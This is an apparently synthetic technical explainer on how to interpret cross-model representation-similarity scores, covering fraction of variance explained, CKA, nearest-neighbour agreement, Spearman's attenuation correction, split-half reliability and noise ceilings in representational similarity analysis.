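# Noise ceilings and achievable upper bounds for cross-model representation reconstruction

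## What a cross-model reconstruction score is and why its maximum is unknown

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. To find out whether two networks have learned similar things, researchers often try to predict one network's activations from the other's, or compare the two sets in some other way, and report a score on a scale that ends at 1. A score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score achievable in that comparison, which may be below 1. It might mean that the networks share nearly everything they could share, or that they differ in ways worth explaining.

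Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported a much lower score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argues that different kinds of networks are converging on one way of representing the world. As part of their evidence, they compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models, then measured how closely the two kinds of model matched in which items they represented as similar. Agreement rose as the language models got better, but it reached only 0.16. The paper left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain. Its own argument gives some reason to doubt that a score of 1 was achievable, since a caption leaves out much of what a picture contains, and scores rose when the comparison was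 repeated with longer captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) have since supplied baselines that help to interpret the 0.16.

### How researchers obtain a score

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. This vector has 2,048 entries in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,152 in Gemma-3-1B, so subtracting one from the other is impossible. Equal widths would not help much, because nothing in training makes the seventh entry in one model correspond to the seventh entry in another.

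Researchers usually fit a map from the source model's activations to the target model's. Most maps are linear and predict the target activation y from the source activation x as ŷ = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. Running both models on the same inputs gives pairs (x, y). The researcher chooses W and b to make the squared error small on some of these pairs, then computes the score on pairs not used for fitting.

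Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, follow this procedure for 42 ordered pairs of language models, using a map somewhat more flexible than a linear one. For each prompt, they record the activations at the final token, because it is the only position where a model of this type has access to the whole prompt. They fit the maps on 1,030 conversations, holding some out to choose settings, and test them on 300 other prompts. The separate test set is essential because, if the source activations have 2,048 entries, even a linear map can generally reproduce any targets on 1,030 training pairs, including random numbers.

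One can also collect much more data by using every token instead of one per prompt. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps between four language models of one to two billion parameters on 1.7 million token positions, with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. On text not used for fitting, the maps recovered an average of 0.610 of the target's variance.

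Studies that use every token, unlike those that use only the final one, have to match tokens between models that split text differently. One model may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, pair the activations by stepping through both token sequences together. If the current tokens spell the same text, they form a pair. If not, the algorithm adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match, then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side. So "1989" is paired with "9", in the hope that the activation at "9" carries the meaning of the whole number, and the activation at "198" is discarded. The method aligned more than 99% of their test texts. Ognev and colleagues extended it to four models and found that 93% of the matches needed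 only one token from each model. Between 91% and 93% of each model's tokens ended up in the paired data, so a score computed this way leaves out 7% to 9% of them.

### What the common measures compare

For a prediction of this kind a natural score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

Here yᵢ is the target model's activation on input i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, ȳ is the target's mean activation over the test data, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries. The numerator is the map's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error from predicting the mean every time. A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the mean scores 0, and a prediction worse than the mean scores below 0, with no lower limit. The division matters because typical activation lengths in the four models of Ognev and colleagues differ by three orders of magnitude,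 so raw errors can't be compared across targets. The sums pool all entries, so entries that vary more have more influence on the score.

Correlation is more forgiving than the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It is calculated between the predicted and actual values of each entry of the target vector across inputs, then averaged over entries. The result does not change if the predictions are all too high by the same amount or all too small by the same factor. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained probes, small predictors that read some quantity off a model's activations. For three of the quantities, the average value was so far from zero that the probe's constant term could not reach it during training. The correlation was nearly the same as when the targets had a mean of zero, but the FVE fell to between −1.57 and −2.75. The two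 scales differ even without such an offset. For an ordinary least-squares fit, the FVE for a single entry is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.77 and an FVE of 0.6 can describe the same fit.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the predicted vector and the actual one. It ignores their lengths, so a prediction that points in the right direction but has half the correct length still scores 1.

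Other measures need no map, because they compare relations among inputs within one model with the same relations within the other. Neuroscientists introduced the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of the distances between a system's responses to every pair of inputs. For 1,024 inputs it holds 523,776 distinct distances, and one can correlate the table from one system with the table from another whatever the widths of their vectors. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works in a similar spirit. In its linear form, which Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, uses, it is

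CKA(u, v) = ‖Cov(u, v)‖² / (‖Cov(u)‖ ‖Cov(v)‖)

where Cov(u, v) is the matrix of covariances between the entries of one model's activations and the entries of the other's, Cov(u) and Cov(v) are the same thing within each model, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating either set of activations, or multiplying it by a constant, leaves the value as it was.

The 0.16 reported by Huh and colleagues is a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, they found the k = 10 nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists, then averaged over inputs. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. They computed this for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest value. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend.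 CKA also depends on the distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they saw no particular reason to care whether two models agree on those distances.

| Measure | Needs a fitted map? | Range | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | Yes | Up to 1, no lower limit | Nothing in the prediction error, but small-variance entries count for little |
| Correlation per entry | Yes | −1 to 1 | A constant offset or positive rescaling of the predictions |
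| Cosine similarity | Yes | −1 to 1 | The length of the vectors |
| Correlation between RDMs | No | −1 to 1 | Rotation and overall scale, with ordinary distances |
| CKA (linear) | No | 0 to 1 | The mean, rotation and overall scale |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | No | 0 to 1 | Everything beyond the k nearest, and their order |

You can infer little about a value on one of these scales from a value on another. This is also true of their maxima, so a known ceiling for CKA does not help determine the ceiling for an FVE.

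### Why centring matters

The denominator of FVE subtracts the target's mean, but many papers skip this step and divide by Σ‖yᵢ‖², the total squared size of the activations. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) report a score of this kind in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. They call it explained variance, which they say is customary, but note that it is actually a share of the squared norm.

The difference can be large. The average squared size of an activation is the squared size of the mean plus the variance around it. Suppose that each makes up half. Someone who knows nothing about the input and predicts the mean every time then makes an error equal to the variance, which is half of the total, and scores 0.5 on the uncentred measure. On the centred measure the same prediction scores 0. More generally, if m is the share of the squared size that lies in the mean, then

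uncentred score = m + (1 − m) × FVE

When m is 0.5, an FVE of 0.6 becomes 0.8, and when m is 0.9, it becomes 0.96. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. If all activations have the same length and the mean accounts for half their squared size, always predicting the mean gives an average cosine of about 0.71.

Activations in language models can have large means. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the length of the mean relative to the typical length of an activation in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. This ratio generally grew during training, especially in the early and middle layers. Among the largest 0.1% of entries in deep layers, the mean typically came to account for about 95% of the squared value. That figure covers only extreme entries and does not directly give m for a whole layer, so m has to be measured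 for the model at hand.

Centring does not remove every distortion. Cagnetta and Acevedo describe a few tokens, including the first in each text, whose activations are ten to a hundred times longer than any others. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, these tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error until the two researchers excluded them. Such tokens can also raise a score. If one token in 300 had an activation that was always the same and a hundred times longer than the rest, it would account for about 97% of the variance, and a map that only distinguished this token from the others would reach an FVE of about 0.97. Ognev and colleagues checked for such tokens at the layers they used and found none, which makes their score of 0.610 easier to trust.

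### What the score could have been

A ceiling is the highest score attainable under stated conditions, which include the data, the map and the measure. A floor is the score to expect when the two models share no learned structure. Both affect how a score should be interpreted. An FVE of 0.6 is nearly as good as possible if the ceiling is 0.65, but well below the maximum if the ceiling is 1. The floor is not always 0. In the comparison with 1,024 Wikipedia items, random neighbour lists would agree at a rate of about 0.01.

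The word "ceiling" can mean either a bound or a reference. A bound is a value that no score can exceed if certain assumptions hold. The standard example comes from neuroscience, where researchers fit a map from a network's activations to brain recordings and score it on held-out data, much as above. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that the recordings vary between trials even when the stimulus is the same, and that this noise puts a hard limit on the variance any deterministic model could predict. A reference is a score that a comparable system reached, which another system may exceed. Ognev and colleagues use "ceiling" in this second sense, for the score of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a learned dictionary) trained for one model alone. Two models that they later attached to their shared dictionary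 scored 1.006 and 1.010 times that value.

The neuroscientists' bound cannot be applied directly to two artificial networks. A network that reads the same input twice gives practically the same activations, so there is no trial-to-trial noise from which to estimate a limit, yet scores still fall well short of 1. Several causes can produce the shortfall, alone or together. The measurement may be unreliable, as when a single caption stands in for a whole scene and, as Kutlu points out, another caption of the same scene would have stressed other details. The map may be too restricted, since a linear map cannot reproduce a target that depends nonlinearly on the source. There may be too little data to fit the map well, since a linear map between two models of width 2,048 has more than four million weights. Training runs vary, so even two models with the same architecture and recipe end up with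 somewhat different activations if they start from different random seeds. The models may also really differ in what they represent, for instance because their training data differed in noise or quantity, the two factors that *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) examines.

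## How repeated measurements set a maximum score

Experimenters can show an animal the same photograph many times, measure how much a neuron's response varies between trials, and use that variation to calculate the score a perfect model would get. Psychologists developed the mathematics for mental tests between 1904 and 1910, and neuroscientists later applied it to brain recordings.

### The best score on a noisy target

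Take a single entry of the target, such as one neuron's response to each of 100 photographs, and write every measured value as

y = s + e

The signal s is what the average of the measurement y would be over infinitely many repetitions of the same photograph, and the noise e is the remainder, y − s. If the noise is independent of the signal, their variances add, so Var(y) = Var(s) + Var(e).

A perfect model predicts s for every photograph. It still misses y by e each time, so its fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

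maximum FVE = 1 − Var(e) / Var(y) = Var(s) / Var(y)

This ratio is the reliability of the measurement, the share of its variance that repeats. Call it R. The maximum correlation is different. Since the noise does not covary with the signal, Cov(s, y) is just Var(s), and

maximum correlation = Var(s) / √(Var(s) × Var(y)) = √R

If the signal has twice the variance of the noise, a perfect model has an FVE of 0.67 and a correlation of 0.82.

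*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a blog post on the method, includes a proof that no other model can get a higher correlation. A model's output depends only on the photograph, so it cannot covary with the noise. Its covariance with y therefore equals its covariance with s, which is at most the product of the standard deviations of the output and s. The output reaches that limit only if it equals s, up to a constant shift and a positive scaling factor. Shifting or rescaling s lowers its FVE, so only s itself reaches the maximum on that scale.

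In *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (2016), Schoppe, Harper and colleagues recommend dividing a model's correlation by this maximum to allow for the noise. The square of the result is the share of the explainable variance that the model explains. Dividing a variance-based score by R also gives such a share, and the two methods nearly agree for good predictions. They diverge for bad ones because variance-based scores can fall far below zero. When Schoppe and colleagues predicted the responses of 77 neurons in ferrets' auditory cortex to natural sounds, the variance-based share averaged 15%. Setting the negative values to zero would have lifted the average above 19%.

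This ceiling accounts for only one possible cause of a low score. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, call it the test-data noise ceiling, because it is the score the true model would get with unlimited training data and noise only in the test data. They note that a more realistic ceiling would also account for the size of the training set and the fitting algorithm, and that nobody had yet proposed one.

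### When the source is noisy too

The model above had an exact input. Often both of the things that researchers correlate are measurements, so write x = s_x + e_x and y = s_y + e_y, where the two noises are independent of each other and of the signals. On average, the noise does not change the covariance between x and y, because a high error in one is as likely to occur with a low error in the other as with a high one. It does increase both variances, which appear in the denominator of the correlation. So

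observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_x × R_y)

This lowering is called attenuation, and Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904. The true correlation can be at most 1, so the observed correlation can be at most √(R_x × R_y). Two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 can therefore correlate at no more than √0.72, or about 0.85. A linear prediction of one from the other can reach an FVE of at most 0.72, and only if it shrinks its predictions towards the mean to allow for the noise in x, which an ordinary least-squares fit does automatically.

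Attenuation can be severe. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, examined 24 tasks that measure how well people suppress a distracting response, such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The noise from trial to trial was about eight times as large as the real variation between people. In an illustration with 200 simulated people and a typical number of trials, a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks shrank to 0.33. Correlations in real studies are even lower, and the highest of the twelve published ones they list between the Stroop task and a similar task is 0.23. Some psychologists conclude that the tasks draw on different abilities, while others suspect that noise is hiding a common one. A low score between two neural networks can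 raise much the same dispute. Testing more people makes the estimate more precise but leaves it just as far below the true value, and only more trials per person reduce the attenuation.

Predicting one brain region from another is the closest parallel in brain research to predicting one network from another. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* fitted linear maps from neocortical activity to cerebellar activity. Noise in the neocortical data passes through the map, so the ceiling has to account for the reliability of the map's predictions rather than that of the raw recordings. To estimate this reliability, the paper applied the same weights to two sessions of neocortical data and correlated the two sets of predictions. The ceiling is the square root of the product of this correlation and the correlation between the two sessions of cerebellar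 data. A map that averages over many noisy voxels (the small cubes into which a brain scan divides tissue) can produce predictions that are much more reliable than any single voxel. Two maps fitted to the same data can therefore have different ceilings, each being the score to expect if that map's fitted weights were the true ones.

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used the formula with a neural network on one side. They trained small prediction modules on top of existing vision networks to predict how authentic AI-generated images would seem to people. For the human side, they estimated the reliability of the average rating given by 25 people. For the model side, they trained ten versions of each module from different random seeds and averaged the correlations between the predictions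 of all 45 pairs. They then took the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This treats differences between training runs as noise, which makes sense for questions about the training recipe but less sense for questions about one particular trained network, whose predictions do not vary.

√(R_x × R_y) is an upper bound only if the errors in x and y are independent. If the errors rise and fall together, for example because a slow drift in a scanner affects two brain regions, the observed correlation can be higher than the true one. Spearman's correction holds only for additive, uncorrelated errors, but *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* (2020) gives formulas for correlated errors.

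### Estimating reliability from two halves

The signal cannot be observed directly, so researchers have to estimate R from the repetitions. The usual method is to split the repetitions of each input at random into two halves, average within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across inputs. The halves share the signal but not the noise. If S is the variance of the signal and N the noise variance of a half-average, they correlate at

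r = S / (S + N)

which is the reliability of an experiment with half as many repetitions. The average over all the repetitions has only half as much noise variance, so its reliability is S / (S + N/2). Replacing N with S(1 − r)/r gives the Spearman–Brown correction, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

Suppose an experimenter shows each photograph 20 times, and the average of ten trials correlates at 0.50 with the average of the other ten. The reliability of the 20-trial average is 2 × 0.50 / 1.50, or 0.67. A perfect model scored against that average would have an FVE of 0.67 and a correlation of √0.67, or 0.82.

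With k times as many repetitions, the reliability R becomes kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Going from 20 trials to 40 would raise the reliability in this example from 0.67 to 0.80 and the maximum correlation to 0.89. A single trial would have a reliability of only 0.09 and a maximum correlation of 0.30. Rouder and colleagues stress that a task's reliability is meaningless without the number of trials, and the same is true of a noise ceiling.

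Schoppe and colleagues calculate that 20 trials can be split into two halves in 92,378 ways, each giving a slightly different r. Most researchers average over a random selection of splits. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, used 10, Re Depaolini and Hasson used 20, and *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* used 1,000 for one of its estimates. Schoppe and colleagues showed that splitting is unnecessary. One can estimate the signal variance by measuring how much the response to the same input varies across trials, dividing this noise variance by the number of trials, and subtracting the result from the variance of the trial average.

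The split-half method can fail when the signal is weak. With few inputs, r can be negative by chance, so its square root can't be used as a ceiling. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues set the ceiling to zero in such cases. This biases the estimates upward, because it raises those that came out too low by chance without lowering those that came out too high.

The Spearman–Brown correction also assumes that every repetition has the same expected value and equally large, independent noise. It was designed for correlations between averages and can give wrong predictions for a measure like centred kernel alignment (CKA), so it needs checking before being used that way. Representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) have a different kind of ceiling.

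### Mistaking reliability for the maximum correlation

Split-half reliability is the maximum FVE, and its square root is the maximum correlation. Because split-half reliability is computed from a correlation, it is easy to compare it directly with a model's correlation by mistake. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) wrote *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* to warn against this.

In the example above, suppose a model's predictions correlate with the 20-trial average at 0.60. Someone who takes the reliability of 0.67 as the ceiling will report that the model has reached 90% of it. The maximum correlation is actually 0.82, so the correct figure is 73%. The model explains 0.36 of the variance out of a possible 0.67, or 54%. It is missing nearly half of the explainable variance, but a reader who sees 90% will think there is almost nothing left to explain.

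The mistake multiplies the normalised score by 1/√R, so it inflates scores most where the data are noisiest. It raises the score by 11% at a reliability of 0.81 and doubles it at 0.25. It can also make a model seem to do better in one brain region than in another only because the first region's recordings are noisier.

Van Bree and colleagues systematically surveyed the literature and found that this misreading is the most common interpretation of ceilings estimated from split-half reliability. The percentages of the ceiling published in brain-prediction studies may therefore be too high, and before comparing them with other results, one should check whether the researchers took the square root of the reliability.

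*Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles of visual processing in humans* (2026) uses another convention. The study measured electrical brain responses to images, each shown ten times in the test set. The lower bound of the ceiling is the correlation between two five-trial averages, and the upper bound is the correlation between one five-trial average and the ten-trial average. If the two five-trial averages correlate at 0.50, the range is 0.50 to 0.87, which contains the correct value of 0.82. The upper bound needs caution because the five-trial average is part of the ten-trial average, so the two would correlate at about 0.71 even for pure noise.

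### When repetitions are not really identical

The methods so far assume that each repetition contains the same signal, which is often doubtful, especially when the "repetitions" are different people who watched the same film. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, by Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, examines what happens when this assumption fails. It describes the repeatable part of a recording as a weighted sum of underlying signals that the stimulus evokes. In what the paper calls the homogeneous regime, the weights are the same in every trial. In the heterogeneous regime, they vary because brains differ in their anatomy, or because a person's state or the position of the electrodes changes between sessions.

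They compare five common estimators, two for models that predict an average over trials and three for models that predict single trials. Researchers usually predict single trials when they fit a separate map for each person.

| Estimator | For predicting | What one computes | Homogeneous regime | Heterogeneous regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half with Spearman–Brown (SHSB) | Trial average | Corrected correlation between half-averages, then its square root | Correct for an even number of equally noisy trials | Too low, less so with more trials |
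| Across-trial variance (ATV) | Trial average | Variance of the average minus the noise variance, as a share of the former, then its square root | Correct | Too low, less so with more trials |
| Leave-one-out correlation (LOOC) | Single trial | Correlation of one trial with the average of the others | Approaches the ceiling from below | Stays too low |
| Trial-to-mean correlation (TTMC) | Single trial | Correlation of one trial with the average of all, including itself | Usually approaches the ceiling from above | Too low once there are many trials |
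| Leave-one-out prediction (LOOP) | Single trial | Accuracy of a linear prediction of one trial from the others | Lower bound | Lower bound |

For four of the five, they derived closed-form expressions, which hold up to an error that shrinks as recordings get longer. Let A be the variance of the average signal, σ² the noise variance of a single trial, n the number of trials, and V the variance of the weights across trials, summed over the underlying signals. For models of the trial average,

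true ceiling² = A / (A + σ²/n)

ATV² = (A − V/(n − 1)) / (A + σ²/n)

In the homogeneous regime, V is zero and the ATV estimate equals the true ceiling. Otherwise the estimate is too low, because the method counts real differences between trials as noise. For example, if four people's brains respond without noise but with weights that vary so much that V equals A, the average of their responses is perfectly predictable and the true ceiling is 1. The ATV estimate is √(1 − 1/3), or 0.82. The SHSB estimate has the same numerator as the ATV estimate when averaged over all possible splits, and the two estimates were nearly equal on the brain recordings.

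Adding trials fixes this problem for trial averages but not for single trials. As n grows, LOOC and TTMC both approach the true single-trial ceiling multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the angle between that trial's weights and the average weights. For example, if each trial is a different person and one person's weights are at 45 degrees to the average, the estimate for that person approaches 71% of the true ceiling, however many other people the researchers scan.

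LOOP avoids that limit because a linear map can recombine the other people's signals to match those of the person left out. Maier and colleagues have no closed form for LOOP, but they show that when recordings have many more time points than predictors, it equals the true ceiling times the cosine of another angle, between the person's noise-free signal and the set of signals that linear combinations of the other recordings can produce. This angle can shrink towards zero as more people are added. But real recordings are short. Predicting one person's primary visual cortex from the 296 voxels of each of 15 others involves 4,440 predictors, while a 48-minute film yields only 1,976 time points, so the map overfits and the estimate falls. Researchers often extrapolate LOOP to an infinite number of people along an exponential curve, but this does not solve the problem, because the curve levels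 off too fast and does not account for overfitting. Ten of the 23 published studies that Maier and colleagues list use LOOP, and all ten concern language.

They tested these results on three datasets. In the first, one person saw 100 images 12 times each in an fMRI scanner. In the second, one person wearing scalp electrodes saw 200 images 80 times each. In the third, 16 people watched the first episode of the TV series *Sherlock* in a scanner. Nobody knows the true ceiling of a real recording, so the researchers also generated synthetic data that resembled each dataset and had a known ceiling. In the synthetic data for a single person with constant weights, ATV and SHSB matched the true ceiling, except that they were slightly too high when the ceiling was low and there were few trials. In the synthetic data based on *Sherlock*, both were too low. TTMC, which some use as an upper bound, fell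 below the true ceiling from about eight trials on, and LOOP levelled off far below it.

The evidence from the real recordings is less direct. The estimators behaved much as the theory predicts, but many combinations of noise and weight differences would produce the same curves. Given these data, the true ceiling for trial averages could lie anywhere between the ATV estimate and 1. Even repeated viewings by one person may not give a reliable ceiling, since a brain can respond differently to an image once it is familiar.

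The ceiling also depends on what counts as signal. Maier and colleagues count everything repeatable within a trial, including one person's peculiarities. A test of whether a model captures what human brains have in common would count only the signals that most people share, which would lower the true ceiling. The estimators would still be biased downwards, because people also differ in how they combine the shared signals.

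### Reporting an interval, and scores above the ceiling

When only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, the true ceiling lies somewhere between that bound and 1. The normalised score is therefore at least the raw score and at most the raw score divided by the lower bound. Maier and colleagues recommend reporting these two values as an interval, with the upper end clipped at 1. A raw correlation of 0.60 with a lower bound of 0.82 gives an interval from 0.60 to 0.73. With a lower bound of 0.50, the interval runs from 0.60 to 1, and the data do not show whether the model could be improved.

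Without clipping, the second case would give a normalised score of 1.2. A perfect model would score 1, so a higher value means that the estimated ceiling is too low or the raw score is too high. One possible reason is the missing square root. In the earlier example, any correlation between 0.67 and 0.82 would exceed the mistaken ceiling but not the correct one. Variation between people can also produce such a score, as can a recording too short for LOOP. Maier and colleagues think that LOOP's tendency to underestimate the ceiling may explain why models of brain responses so often exceed ceilings computed with it. Noise shared by the source and the target can also raise the raw score.

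Chance alone can also push a corrected correlation above 1. Reliabilities are estimates, and dividing by a small, uncertain number makes the result unstable. When Rouder and colleagues simulated typical task data with a true correlation of 0.80, Spearman's correction gave values from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives a real example, in which two self-concept questionnaires correlated at 0.57 among 488 sixth-graders. The reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.555 and the corrected value is 1.03. The usual 95% confidence interval, which treats the reliabilities as exact, runs from 0.92 to 1. Moss's version allows for the error in them and starts at 0.89. With only 100 people, reliabilities of 0.5 and an observed correlation of 0.6, the lower end drops further, from 0.95 to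 0.84.

Averages over many recording sites are especially vulnerable to errors in the estimated ceiling, because researchers often divide each site's score by its own ceiling before averaging. A voxel with a score of 0.10 and an estimated ceiling of 0.05 contributes a value of 2, as much as two voxels that the model predicts perfectly. Clipping such values to 1 limits their effect on the average but hides evidence of a problem with the ceiling, so it helps to report how many values were clipped.

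Normalised scores below 1 can also be wrong. If the same drift or other disturbance affects several trials, every estimator in the table counts it as signal. The ceiling is then too high, and a good model looks worse than it is.

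## The noise ceiling in representational similarity analysis

The ceilings described so far apply to predictions of the responses themselves, often made through a fitted map. Neuroscientists often compare representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) instead, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). They usually estimate its noise ceiling from how well different people's RDMs agree, so the ceiling depends on the number of people, how alike their brains are, and the noise in the recordings.

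### From responses to a score

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the procedure and introduce a noise ceiling for it. Comparing a neural network with a brain region takes four steps:

1. Show every subject the same images, and record the region's response to each image as a list of numbers, one per voxel or electrode.
2. For each subject, compute the distance between the responses to every pair of images. These distances make up the subject's RDM. For 92 images there are 4,186 of them.
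3. Give the network the same images and compute an RDM from its activations.
4. Correlate the network's RDM with each subject's RDM across all pairs of images, and average the correlations over subjects.

The score is therefore the average agreement with individual subjects. Agreement with the subjects' average is usually higher, because averaging removes noise.

Noise makes ordinary distances too large, because two noisy recordings of the same response almost never match. If the same images are noisier in every subject, this error adds the same false pattern to every subject's RDM. In *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by estimating the difference between two responses from separate parts of the data and multiplying the estimates. The noise then cancels on average, so the estimated distance between identical responses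 can be positive or negative but averages zero.

The type of correlation matters too. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the distances, because a brain scanner may stretch large and small distances differently. When some models predict exact ties, they prefer Kendall's τA, which counts how many pairs of distances both RDMs put in the same order. A model that represents only categories, for example, might give all pairs of animals the same distance. In a simulation with 12 subjects and a known true RDM, two such models scored significantly higher than the true model on the more common Spearman correlation, and all three fell within the ceiling range. Only the true model fell within the range when Kendall's τA was used.

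### The upper and lower bounds

Nili and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the expected score of the true model, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) that underlies all the subjects' data. This RDM is unknown, so they estimate upper and lower bounds on the ceiling.

The upper bound is the mean correlation between each subject's RDM and the average RDM of all subjects. It is too high because the average includes each subject's own noise. The lower bound is the mean correlation between each subject's RDM and the average RDM of the other subjects. This removes the overlap, but an average over a limited number of noisy RDMs is still noisy and predicts the remaining subject less well than the true RDM would. Schütt and colleagues describe both bounds as scores of an extremely flexible model that can produce any RDM. The upper bound is its score on the subjects used for fitting,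 and the lower bound is its score on a new subject.

The upper bound is exact for some correlation measures, as Kriegeskorte, in *Advanced topics in RSA*, explains with a geometric argument. Write each subject's RDM as a list of distances, subtract its mean and scale it to length 1. Two lists a and b treated in this way, with correlation r, satisfy

‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − r)

Finding the RDM with the highest average correlation is then the same as finding the one with the smallest average squared distance to the subjects, and the mean of a set of points has that property. No RDM of any kind can score higher on these subjects. The argument works only if the researcher transforms the RDMs before averaging them, in a way that depends on the measure:

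| Measure | Transformation before averaging | Is the average the exact optimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | Yes |
| Spearman correlation | Replace distances with their ranks | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | Scale to length 1 | Yes |
| Kendall's τA | Replace distances with their ranks | No |

For Kendall's τA, Nili and colleagues start from the average ranks and search step by step for a better RDM. Schütt and colleagues find the average ranks a reasonable approximation and use them without searching, so a model could in principle score slightly above their upper bound.

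The lower bound does not limit scores in this way. It is a reference, and a good enough model should exceed it.

### What the bounds look like for pure noise

How far apart the bounds lie depends on the number of subjects n and on the correlation c between the RDMs of two subjects. Suppose that c is the same for every pair, and that all subjects share one true RDM with equal and independent noise. By Spearman's attenuation formula, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their correlations with the true RDM, so the true model correlates with each subject at √c. For Pearson correlations the three values are

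upper bound = √[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

true ceiling = √c

lower bound = c / √[(1 + (n − 2)c) / (n − 1)]

The upper bound is the average correlation of n unit vectors with their mean, which equals the length of that mean. If the recordings contain only noise, c is 0, so the true ceiling and the lower bound are also 0, but the upper bound is 1/√n.

| Subjects | Pure noise (c = 0): lower to upper | c = 0.25, true ceiling 0.50: lower to upper |
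|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.66 |
| 12 | 0 to 0.29 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 20 | 0 to 0.22 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 61 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

With four subjects, an upper bound of 0.50 is thus what one would expect from recordings with no signal at all.

Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, checked this on real data. Their main analysis used EEG recordings from 61 people looking at 55 street scenes in Berlin. Before a scene appeared, when the recording couldn't contain a response to it, the upper bound averaged 0.128, which is 1/√61, and the lower bound averaged 0.000. Tan and Deng therefore report all scores as a percentage of the lower bound.

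In the period they used to compare models, from 150 to 500 milliseconds, the lower bound was 0.193. The best of 17 sets of features, a layer of the vision model DINOv2, scored 0.098, or 51% of that bound. Dividing by a lower bound somewhat inflates a score, so they also corrected for noise another way. They correlated the same layer with the average RDM of all participants, which gave 0.390, and divided this by the square root of that average's reliability (0.732) to get 0.456. The square of this value indicates that the layer explained 21% of the reliable variance in the brain's RDM.

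A disturbance that all subjects share can inflate the lower bound, even though noise specific to one subject cannot. The Berlin scenes were split into two blocks, and the split was the same for every participant. Any difference between the blocks therefore made scenes from different blocks look less alike in everyone's RDM. Before Tan and Deng corrected for this, an RDM that recorded only which block each scene belonged to reached 78% of the lower bound. The correction reduced that RDM's score to about zero and the lower bound from 0.281 to 0.193, which means nearly a third of the original bound had come from the design of the experiment.

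### Computing the ceiling in the same way as the score

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 model representations with inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region that supports object recognition, in humans and monkeys in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. The closest was AlexNet, a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, but none of its layers reached the noise ceiling for the human data. They then trained three classifiers on its features to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other images, and bodies from other images. They fitted a weight for each layer and classifier to the human RDM and tested the weighted combination on images not used in the fitting. The combination reached the ceiling, and they concluded that it fully explained their IT data.

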